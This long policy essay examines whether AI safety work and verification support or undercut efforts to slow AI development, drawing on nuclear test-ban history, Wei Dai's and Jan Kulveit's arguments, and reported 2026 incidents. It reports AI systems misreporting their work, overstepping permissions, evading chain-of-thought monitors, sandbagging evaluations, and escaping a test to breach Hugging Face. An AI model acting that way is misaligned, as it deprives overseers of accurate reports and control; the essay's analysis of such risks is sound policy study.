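By 1958, radioactive fallout had made a ban on nuclear tests popular, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to negotiate one. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts and inspections of suspicious events would be enough to police a ban on underground explosions down to about five kilotons. Data from American tests that autumn suggested that telling small explosions from earthquakes was harder than the experts had thought. In 1959, American physicists calculated that a country could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

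The negotiators disagreed over how many unexplained tremors inspectors could investigate on site. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as a cover for spying, offered two or three. In August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could monitor from outside, and left underground tests legal. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and because there was less fallout, the public put less pressure on them to stop.

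The dispute also led the United States to fund seismology, including a worldwide network of standard seismographs in the 1960s. Researchers learned to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that travel along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an explosion typically produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake. By 1974, seismologists could detect explosions far smaller than the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to for underground tests that year.

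A complete ban still did not follow. In talks between 1977 and 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to monitoring stations on its territory and to voluntary inspections, but American weapons laboratories and military chiefs wanted to keep testing. The Reagan administration decided in 1982 not to resume the talks, citing verification among its reasons. In 1986, private American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site with Soviet permission. American tests continued until 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium after the end of the Cold War.

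The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide monitoring system of 337 stations and laboratories, with on-site inspections once it is in force. President Clinton signed it on the first day. In October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Ratification needed 67. Opponents argued that very small tests could escape detection and that weapons might become unreliable without testing. In 2002 the US National Academy of Sciences judged that the system could identify explosions of a tenth of a kiloton in hard rock across most of the northern hemisphere. The United States has never ratified the treaty.

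Verification was not sufficient. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty even though detection had improved for more than thirty years. Verification wasn't strictly necessary for restraint either, since the United States stopped testing four years before that treaty existed and carried out no nuclear explosion for more than thirty years afterwards. But it did affect which binding limits governments would accept. The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that each side could monitor from outside. Verification may not fully explain that choice, because the armed forces on both sides wanted to continue testing and the gap in the treaty allowed them to.

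Better verification seems to help mainly when both governments already want an agreement and only the fear of cheating stops them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one. Domestic politics can create that openness. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Governments can also reach a deal without friendly relations, as they did with the 1963 treaty, only ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

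Adequate verification would be harder for AI than for nuclear testing, for at least two reasons. First, a training run inside an ordinary-looking data centre may be hard to recognise from outside, whereas an underground explosion sends seismic waves across borders. Second, secretly building superintelligence might be decisive, while a small secret nuclear test would have given a superpower only a minor advantage. The larger advantage from cheating means a larger G in Coe and Vaynman's condition, so monitoring would need to be better. Lack of verification is therefore more likely to be a real obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear testing after the 1970s.

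### Software progress that chip counts miss

A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use the same estimate of algorithmic progress as Carlsmith. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval or monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of improvement at once.

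One proposal would ban both large training runs and research that makes general AI more capable. Its supporters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could use interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to check what those people are working on. This is possible, but research is harder to detect than a large data centre, and closely watching the researchers would seriously intrude on their privacy.

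Readers of *AI 2040: Plan A* raised the same objection. One wanted governments to restrict the sharing of new methods among researchers, which Plan A does not do. A co-author replied that such secrecy would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to it if there were the political will. Another reader pointed out that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. Chip verification could then no longer sustain the deal, and each government would have to be convinced that the algorithm was too dangerous to use even if its rival might be using it.

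This objection limits how long chip verification can support a slowdown. But verification has some use, because leading developers still depend on very large numbers of chips, and a few years might be enough for important safety research.

### A pause that stores up capacity

Forethought, a research organisation, worries that the collapse of a slowdown deal might lead to an extremely fast intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Plan A holds back software from about 2030 while the world's computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, developers could use all that hardware at once, along with every published algorithm that the consortium had banned.

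Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would take two weeks if the plan collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A government could then gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded, so a government that feared a rival was about to do this would have a reason to cheat first.

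The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Forethought doubts that a government would carry it out. If the United States broke the deal and pulled ahead, China would have to choose between an open race and a strike that would destroy both countries' data centres and much of their economies. The strike might not help China win, because the Americans could have already copied their best model elsewhere. Leaders change and public support for a pause may fade, so the threat could lose credibility just as the stored capacity made it most important. This plan requires verification that detects a violation within hours or days, and political will to act on the result that lasts for a decade or more.

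Forethought tentatively prefers to freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. This would leave less capacity to release, and governments could add hardware later but would be very hard to persuade to destroy hardware they had already built. However, more computing power makes it possible to build capable models whose reasoning people can read, which software progress might not. Better algorithms are also easier to steal than data centres.

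The problem is more serious when the risk without a deal is lower. Forethought accepts that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster hardly matters. But if the risk would otherwise have been 10%, a failed slowdown could make things much worse. Forethought still sympathises with the plan overall and objects mainly to slowdowns that allow hardware to accumulate. The MIRI draft would also leave existing chips in place, which Scher and colleagues admit could make a breakout quick.

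### "Not yet verifiable" as an excuse

A government that doesn't want to slow down can say it would if compliance could be verified. Funding verification research is much cheaper than limiting a profitable industry, and researchers can always find another way that a country could cheat. Such an excuse can be hard to tell from a sincere concern. In the 1980s, for example, the US administration had doubts about verifying limits on nuclear tests and also wanted to keep testing. Requests for new tools, such as the one in "Pacing the Frontier", could give governments a respectable way to postpone deciding whether to slow down.

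The United States may also need verification less than this argument assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and might slow down too. The article concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. But they consider a complete halt, while ChinaTalk considers partial limits and delayed releases. Moderate slowing may therefore be possible without verification, even if a long halt is not.

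But the fear of cheating can also be sincere, and research on verification is then the most direct way to reduce it. Carlsmith warns that assuming a rival will defect can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. Working openly on ways to check a deal can signal that cooperation is still possible. Governments can also start before the verification tools are complete, as Scher and colleagues propose, with limits they can already monitor.

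A government could show that its concern about verification was sincere by stating in advance what chance of detecting a violation it would accept. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that chance need not be close to 100%. If a government won't name a figure, or raises it whenever the technology improves, further research on verification is unlikely to change its policy.

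## Solving visible problems and the decision to deploy

Poor verification gives a government a reason not to slow AI development, but a known fault in an AI system gives the government a reason to forbid the system's release and the developer a reason to delay it. Researchers who repair the fault remove both reasons. If the system also has a fault that nobody in charge has noticed, the repair may lead the developer to release the system sooner with that second fault still in it.

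Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) turns this possibility into a general argument about what safety researchers should work on. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see or understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Plainer words are "visible" and "hidden", as long as "hidden" includes problems that specialists know well but decision makers ignore.

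### Dai's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Decision makers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while a visible problem appears unsolved.
2. A hidden problem does not hold them back, so they may well deploy a system that still has it.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
4. That leaves less time to solve the hidden problems, some of which could cause an existential catastrophe.

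Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk, much like research that makes AI more capable. Work on hidden problems does not have this drawback. He thinks the most important task is to make these problems visible. He considers this almost as good as solving them, because decision makers would then wait for a solution. Solving a hidden problem is less promising, since a company that doesn't understand the problem is unlikely to build the solution into its product.

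His examples of visible problems include AI systems that help terrorists build biological weapons on request. Most AI companies would want to fix that before a release. A few days later, he published a list of problems that includes one he considers still largely hidden, that AI systems may be bad at philosophy. If people rely on AI for safety research or for advice about what to value, mistakes in its philosophical reasoning could be catastrophic. Yet a company seems very unlikely to postpone a launch because its model reasons badly about ethics.

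In this argument, decision makers' mistake is to assume that a system with no visible problems is safe. They can make this mistake even if they are entirely right that researchers have stopped a model from helping terrorists.

### A timeline with one hidden problem

A small example with invented figures shows how much depends on the first step. Suppose a powerful AI system will be ready in year 4 and has one visible and one hidden problem. If unsolved at deployment, the visible problem has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the hidden problem has a 30% chance. Researchers will solve the visible problem in year 8, or by year 4 if more of them work on it. The chance that they have solved the hidden problem grows by 10 percentage points a year, reaching 40% in year 4 and 80% in year 8.

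If decision makers wait until the visible problem is solved, they deploy in year 8 with the smaller effort, and the risk is 20% × 30% = 6%. The larger effort solves the problem sooner, so they deploy in year 4, and the risk triples to 60% × 30% = 18%.

If decision makers deploy in year 4 whatever happens, the result reverses. Without the larger effort, either problem could cause a catastrophe, and the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.82, or about 34%. With the larger effort, only the hidden problem remains, and the risk is 18%. The two middle rows of the table describe decision makers who wait a while and then lose patience.

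| What decision makers do while the visible problem is unsolved | Deployment without the larger effort | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until researchers solve it | Year 8 | 6% | 18% |
| Wait for three years at most | Year 7 | 27% | 18% |
| Wait for one year at most | Year 5 | 32% | 18% |
| Do not wait | Year 4 | 34% | 18% |

With these figures, solving the visible problem does harm only if decision makers would otherwise have delayed deployment until it was solved. Releasing a system early without the problem is better than releasing it with the problem after a long delay. If decision makers will either wait for a solution or not wait at all, the larger effort is harmful when the chance that they wait is above about 58%.

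Suppose that researchers instead use the first four years to make the hidden problem visible. Decision makers who wait would then deploy in year 10, when both problems are solved, with no risk. Solving the hidden problem by year 4 would have allowed them to deploy without risk two years sooner, so "almost as good" is a fair description. But decision makers who don't wait would still deploy in year 4 with a risk of 34%, and the researchers would have achieved nothing. Both of Dai's conclusions therefore depend on decision makers waiting. Making the hidden problem visible is better than solving the visible one only if the chance that they wait is above about 48%.

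The example also assumes that people use the extra time to work on the hidden problem. If nobody does, the problem will be as dangerous in year 8 as in year 4. Dai believes researchers and funders tend to neglect the same problems decision makers can't see. This strengthens his case for working on hidden problems but weakens his case for delaying to allow time to solve them.

A further assumption is that nobody can solve the hidden problem after deployment. One commenter suggested that most of the philosophical problems could wait if the AI system were corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it. But people with the power to correct it might replace good answers with bad ones. Still, a problem that people can safely fix later is not a strong reason to delay deployment.

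### Reasons to doubt that decision makers wait

Several people who commented on Dai's post thought his first step was false, and two of them gave examples of highly visible problems. One pointed out that xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and that about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another, who teaches students who want to work in the media, had for years asked Microsoft's image generator for menthol cigarette advertisements aimed at toddlers. It produced them and only recently began to refuse.

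Software companies also have a commercial reason not to delay deployment. When they sold programs on discs, correcting a fault after the sale was expensive. Now that programs run on company servers, users can find faults and the company can correct them within days. Releasing first and fixing later is sensible for faults that do little damage before they are corrected, but not for a fault that causes a catastrophe the first time it occurs.

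A more pessimistic commenter predicts that competition would lead companies to deploy a system even if everyone could see that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Someone else thought that deploying might even be the right choice for a responsible developer if holding back would leave the field to others. Nobody has tested the prediction. As another participant replied, current systems are not that dangerous, so careless releases today do not show what companies would do when much more was at stake.

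Dai proposes a revision that would rescue the argument from such examples: replacing "visible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to hold back deployment". The first step is then true by definition, and the conclusion applies to fewer problems. Carlsmith's move to Anthropic prompted Dai's post, and a commenter objected that a poor specification of how a model should behave would not make Anthropic slow down. If so, improving the specification makes the model safer without hastening its release, and the revised argument doesn't count against such work. To apply the revised argument, we need to know which problems delay releases in practice.

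### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a visible problem stopped a release. OpenAI confirmed on the 28th that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. Jain said there was a trade-off, since a model that keeps strictly within its instructions may also give up too easily when it hits an obstacle. GPT-6.1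 Astra was less "lazy" in this sense and better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help.

This fits Dai's first step well. Tests exposed a problem, and the people in charge held back an otherwise improved model a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company had launched products before. Mint calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

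But the decision hurt OpenAI less than a long halt would have. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. The faults were also bad for business, since few companies want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI might have been less willing to delay a release over a danger its customers would never notice.

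The decision delayed deployment but not development. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. A commenter on Dai's post had pointed out that a catastrophe could begin during testing or training, before deployment. Mint notes that many of the publicly known incidents with AI agents involved OpenAI models that the company never meant to release. Holding back products does little to reduce the danger from models in training or testing, and it is not evidence that a company or a government would accept limits on research.

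### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 despite a problem it had measured and made public. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

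OpenAI gives reasons for not treating this as an obstacle. Most of the evidence came from tests that told Astra to evade monitoring, and the model was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The decision may have been reasonable, but if those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less of its reasoning. A loss of monitorability makes other problems harder to detect, so by Dai's reasoning it deserved more weight than an ordinary fault.

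The same release also closely fits the rest of his argument. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add safety testing because of the model's cyber capabilities, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports, and went ahead once it judged its safeguards good enough. Progress on the cyber risk thus allowed the release of a model with another problem, which OpenAI knew about but which did not affect the release date.

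A safeguard built for one system can also make later systems easier to deploy. GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October, reaches the Critical level too, and OpenAI reused the protections it had built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI made Terra available to developers and to all users on several subscription plans, at half the price of the model it replaced. Without the earlier work on Astra, OpenAI would presumably have had to delay Terra while it built those protections.

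Developers also don't wait for a fault to disappear completely. At its most careful setting, Terra still made errors in 4.3% of cases on OpenAI's own set of prompts designed to cause them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", so OpenAI was still reporting on a form of dishonesty when it released GPT-6.1 Astra's replacement. Jain's word "bar" is apt because a visible problem stops a release only while it is worse than the developer will accept. A delay can therefore end when researchers reduce the fault somewhat or when executives lower the bar.

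In the example, solving the visible problem helps if decision makers would wait only a short time. The delays to Astra models all lasted weeks, but this does not refute Dai, because they ended when OpenAI judged that it had dealt with the problem or had a better model to offer. They do not show how long it would have waited for a problem it couldn't fix. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause is more informative, because keeping the pledge might have meant a halt of several years. Although it is only one case, it suggests that developers will wait weeks for a visible problem to be solved but may change the rule if the wait would take years.

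Governments might be more patient because they do not lose sales. In June, officials responded to a visible problem by ordering the suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this is not an example of officials waiting years for a solution.

### Other replies to Dai

Even if decision makers do wait, work on visible problems may help with hidden ones. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Paul Christiano, in defense of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. As Dai restates it, Christiano's view is that solving a more visible problem can be a prerequisite for solving a less visible one. On this view, researchers have to learn to align current models before they can align much more capable ones, so RLHF is worth developing for the knowledge and skills it provides.

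The timeline example shows roughly how large this benefit would have to be. Researchers have a 40% chance of solving the hidden problem by year 4 and an 80% chance by year 8. For deployment in year 4 to be as safe as deployment in year 8, work on the visible problem would have to raise the year 4 chance to 80%, which means doubling the pace of progress on the hidden problem. Such a gain is conceivable where the two problems are closely related, but unlikely for something as remote from RLHF as philosophical competence. Dai responds similarly, asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

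Another reply is that problems are easier to solve once people can see them. Researchers can demonstrate a fault in an actual model, try a remedy and check whether it works. One commenter thought safety work would be most valuable just before AI systems become dangerous, when the evidence is clearest, and considered it a mistake to abandon a problem at that point. The same commenter conceded that many other people would be working on the problem by then.

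One commenter was not very worried about false confidence but thought that common remedies for visible problems, above all RLHF, often made the hidden problems worse. A plausible reason is that a model trained to earn high ratings may learn to produce work that only looks good to the people rating it. In the earlier notation, this criticism concerns R_s, the direct effect of a safeguard on risk, whereas Dai's argument concerns w′(s), its effect on will. A method that conceals faults would therefore be harmful even if nobody became less cautious because of it, though fixing that defect would not answer Dai's objection.

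The same commenter was suspicious of the form of Dai's argument, that people should not do something plainly good because others will respond by doing something bad. The standard answer is that "good things are good". It might be better to work on the bad response than to have less of the good thing. Someone objected that this would equally excuse research to make AI more capable, which also does harm only if people deploy the results carelessly. The commenter thought such research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly.

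The suspicion is partly justified, because we can often measure whether a safeguard works but have to guess how executives and legislators will respond to it. In the example, that guess determines whether the effect is positive or negative. Researchers who gave up a proven safeguard would trade a fairly certain benefit for a speculative one. This matters less when someone is choosing between two new projects, since neither has produced anything yet.

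Hidden problems may also be less important than they seem to the people who study them. A commenter feared that Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to "fruitless navel-gazing", and suspected that many neglected problems were neglected for good reason. Dai's list does include subjects that most AI developers would consider remote, such as the foundations of probability and ethics. Neglect alone doesn't show that a problem is important, so each problem needs its own argument.

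### Which work lowers will and which raises it

How much these disagreements affect research priorities depends partly on which problems people count as hidden. A commenter found Dai's basic reasoning in a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who looks for problems that AI companies are not yet working on. In the commenter's view, Dai and more practical researchers both want to work on what decision makers overlook, but they disagree about what that is. Many practical researchers think ordinary alignment problems are still hidden from legislators and executives but will become obvious as AI becomes more capable, and they want solutions to be ready by then. Dai is much less confident that decision makers will ever notice the philosophical problems.

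A safeguard is most likely to reduce political will when it fixes the specific fault that is delaying a release. OpenAI's protections against cyber misuse, for example, ended such a delay, though they may still be well worth having because the fault was dangerous. A safeguard against a fault that isn't delaying a release, such as better monitoring of a model already on sale, should have little effect on political will in this way.

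Technical work can raise political will by exposing faults. Researchers can deliberately train a suspected flaw into a model to show that the flaw is possible and hard to remove. They can also show that existing protections fail. If attacks on safeguards consistently succeed and defences consistently do badly, as one commenter suggested, research on a visible problem becomes an argument for caution. The effect is uncertain, however. In the Astra case, OpenAI's findings about monitorability exposed a fault but did not delay the release. The fault still has to be one that decision makers are willing to delay a release to address.

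Dai's argument applies more to the political will to slow AI development than to the will to require safeguards. Solving a problem can give legislators a measure to require, but it also removes a reason to slow down. One participant in the discussion applied this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which bases its case for a halt mainly on the danger that misaligned AI will take over. After a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers might see no further reason to hold back, even though other existential risks remained.

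Dai suggests, in the follow-up list, that it might be more effective to convince decision makers that there are probably important problems they cannot see. A legislator who believed this would not drop support for a slowdown whenever researchers solved the best-known problem. But the belief is difficult to turn into law, because a rule that delays deployment needs a condition for ending the delay, and no test can establish that all the hidden problems have been solved.

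## Accidents, prevented accidents and public reaction

A safeguard that works prevents an accident and the news reports and official inquiries that would have followed. If politicians act mainly after accidents, safeguards could lower political will even when everybody judges the safeguards correctly. Dai's argument is about known faults that delay a release until researchers repair them. The argument about accidents applies even to a safeguard that nobody outside the company has heard of, because it still prevents an incident that would have served as a warning.

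### Kulveit's argument

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made this argument about measures meant to stop a misaligned AI system from doing damage. He offered it as a guess about how events would unfold. If alignment goes well, he thinks, such measures matter little. If it goes badly, they may remove the moderate failures and leave the largest ones:

1. The world already resists a takeover by any single agent. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, is not easy.
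2. Most misaligned systems that a company's safeguards would stop would therefore have failed anyway, but in public and after doing some damage.
3. Visible damage would have pushed governments to act and AI companies to work harder on alignment.
4. A failure that a company stops internally changes much less, because the company has strong reasons to describe it blandly or say nothing.
5. A system capable enough to get past the safeguards then meets a world that has had no useful warning.

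Kulveit compares such safeguards to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. On this analogy, safeguards make people feel safer than they are, in addition to removing warnings. He also says that in aviation, governments acted on known problems only after people had died.

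As an invented example, suppose there is a 40% chance of a moderate incident, and the reaction to it would cut the later risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The total risk of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%. A safeguard that lowers the chance of the incident to 10% but does nothing else about catastrophes raises the total to 19%. To break even, it would also have to cut the risk of catastrophe directly by about 16% in relative terms. If the reaction would have cut that risk only from 20% to 18%, a direct cut of about 3% would be enough. Kulveit's conclusion therefore depends on both of his expectations, that safeguards will do little against the largest failures and that governments will react strongly to moderate ones.

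The calculation leaves out the people the moderate incident would hurt. One commenter thought it seemed evil to let the world walk knowingly into a medium-sized catastrophe, and distrusted any plan that relies on predicting other people's mistakes. Kulveit replied that he was not advising anyone to create warning incidents, but the commenter had accused him only of arguing against preventing them.

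### Naming the incident

The main reply in the comments asked Kulveit for examples. An incident supports his conclusion only if safeguards would have prevented it, it would provoke a strong response from society, and its risk of catastrophe is low enough for the warning to be worth having.

The critic's best example was a fairly weak AI system that escapes with less than a 1% chance of taking over, then does enough obvious damage to alarm people much more than news of a failed attempt would. The critic considered this unlikely because a power-seeking system would do better to sabotage work quietly or wait until it could win. Outsiders would never see most of this, so only the company could catch it. On this view, looking for misbehaviour inside companies should produce more evidence of danger.

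Kulveit distrusted the attempt to list scenarios in advance. He expected a continuous range of accidents, from small to catastrophic, because seeking power quietly is harder than seeking it visibly and even clever systems make mistakes. The critic expected almost no deadly public accidents until it was too late. They also disagreed about Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that unsettled many users in early 2023. Kulveit cited it as a warning, one he said society would have missed if safeguards had been better. The critic doubted that it had much effect on society. Another participant expected a serious response only when many people lost their jobs.

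The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 comes close to the example the critic asked for. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, at first without either company's knowledge. If OpenAI is right, its product safeguards would have stopped the agents, and the breach ended well short of a catastrophe. It therefore counts in favour of Kulveit's expectation that visible accidents come first. But METR's investigation concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, so the breach is weak evidence of how a power-seeking system would behave. Whether it met the remaining condition, a strong response, depends on what governments did next.

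### Disclosing what companies catch

Kulveit's fourth step assumes that companies can keep near misses private. If the law required companies to report them, a safeguard could prevent damage without hiding the danger. Suppose, in the example above, that each prevented incident is published as a near miss and has half the political effect of an actual incident. The direct cut in catastrophic risk needed for the safeguard to break even then falls from about 16% to 9%.

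AI companies' record of disclosing incidents was mixed in 2026. OpenAI's disclosure brought out others. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that it led Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations, and that Anthropic found its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, not to a deliberate escape. Meta reported similar incidents, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. However, OpenAI was explaining an attack that Hugging Face had already made public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Wiblin complains that the public has still not heard the full story of another incident, in which a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster.

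He sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support mandatory incident reporting like that in the FRONTIER Act. But a reporting law would not guarantee a response. Kulveit expected that no company would shut down if it caught its new model sabotaging its work. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 went further than a bland statement, but neither lasted more than two weeks. Reporting may also get harder. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that more capable models could break the rules of a task in ways that are both harder to detect and more damaging.

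### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more sweeping argument, which at first sight involves no politics. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not save her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. They think AI safety measures may work like the chalk:

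1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur at some point. They define it as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

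It follows that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments does not help them become more dangerous.

An optimist might reject the first premise, hoping that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people somewhere, and that near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, while destruction requires hardly any. They add that even if safety kept pace with danger on average, one bad fluctuation would be enough to cause a failure. One could also reject the second premise, because measures that limit the damage could make a later failure no worse than an early one. They think such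 measures face the same obstacles, but concede that some measures both make failure less likely and limit its damage, as handles on a cliff help a climber avoid falling and provide something to grab in a fall.

The first premise matters more than its plausibility suggests. Suppose a failure this year would do one unit of harm, and the harm from a failure grows by 10% a year as AI becomes more powerful. Suppose also that the chance of a first failure in each year is 50% without safeguards and 20% with them. The table uses these invented figures to give the expected harm from the first failure.

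| When the danger ends | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 1.06 | 0.79 |
| After 10 years | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Never | 1.11 | 1.67 |

If the danger never ends, the argument is correct that failure is certain and safeguards do harm. If it ends after five years, safeguards help, because they make it more likely that no failure happens at all. Governments could end the danger by stopping development, and researchers could do so by finding a method that really works. Safeguards are a good idea if either group is on course to succeed.

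The argument also includes only the first failure. If failures continue and nobody changes course, the expected total over ten years is 8.0 units without safeguards and 3.2 with them. Postponing the first failure is a loss only if that failure would have prevented later ones, most plausibly by leading people to restrict AI. The argument therefore does depend on politics, and it relies on much the same assumption as Kulveit's argument.

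Cappelen and colleagues consider the objection that people learn from failures. They reply that if the reasoning is right about one climb, it is right about every climb. This reply is unconvincing because AI systems do not become weak again after a failure unless somebody restricts them, so the next climb may not start from the ground.

In a footnote, they discuss the opposite possibility, that safety measures might delay failure until it is severe enough to end AI development permanently, whereas an early failure might be too mild to do so. They call this somewhat naive but admit that they have no conclusive argument against it. If mild failures change nothing, preventing them does not reduce political will. The argument about lost warnings therefore applies only to failures that are bad enough to shock governments and small enough for society to recover from.

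### From the breach to the midterms

The incidents of 2026 were far less severe than the 10,000 deaths in that definition, but they are the best available test of how people respond to warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models compromised three organisations |
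| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his proposal to pace development, and President Trump soon dismisses a slowdown |
| 14 September | A committee of the British Parliament calls for an AI Bill |
| 15 September | The press reports that more than 70 British parliamentarians want a ban on superintelligence |
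| Late September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

In September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round human authorities. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but his government said a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq expected this one to get little further without government backing.

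The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel also chairs, made a milder request. It wanted stricter duties for riskier systems, a single regulator and a ban on some uses, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. It complained that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release. The committee's proposal mainly shows a will to require safeguards, whereas Sobel's bill mainly shows a will to slow development.

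Neither Sobel's bill nor the committee's report began with the breach. ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted the bill, had joined a public call for a prohibition in late 2025. In February 2026 Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead an international pause. The incidents gave an existing campaign a new argument and perhaps new supporters. The committee published its report two days after Amodei's essay, so it had probably written most of it before the essay appeared.

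In the United States, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Trump objected to a slowdown, again citing competition with China. The House was in recess until November, so quick legislation was unlikely. The Sanders–Casar bill and the FRONTIER Act, which predates the breach, were still proposals. The White House accord of 29 September was voluntary. Of the responses described here, only some local limits on data centres, which voters approved in the midterm elections, had become binding by mid-November.

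### Opinion polls before and after July

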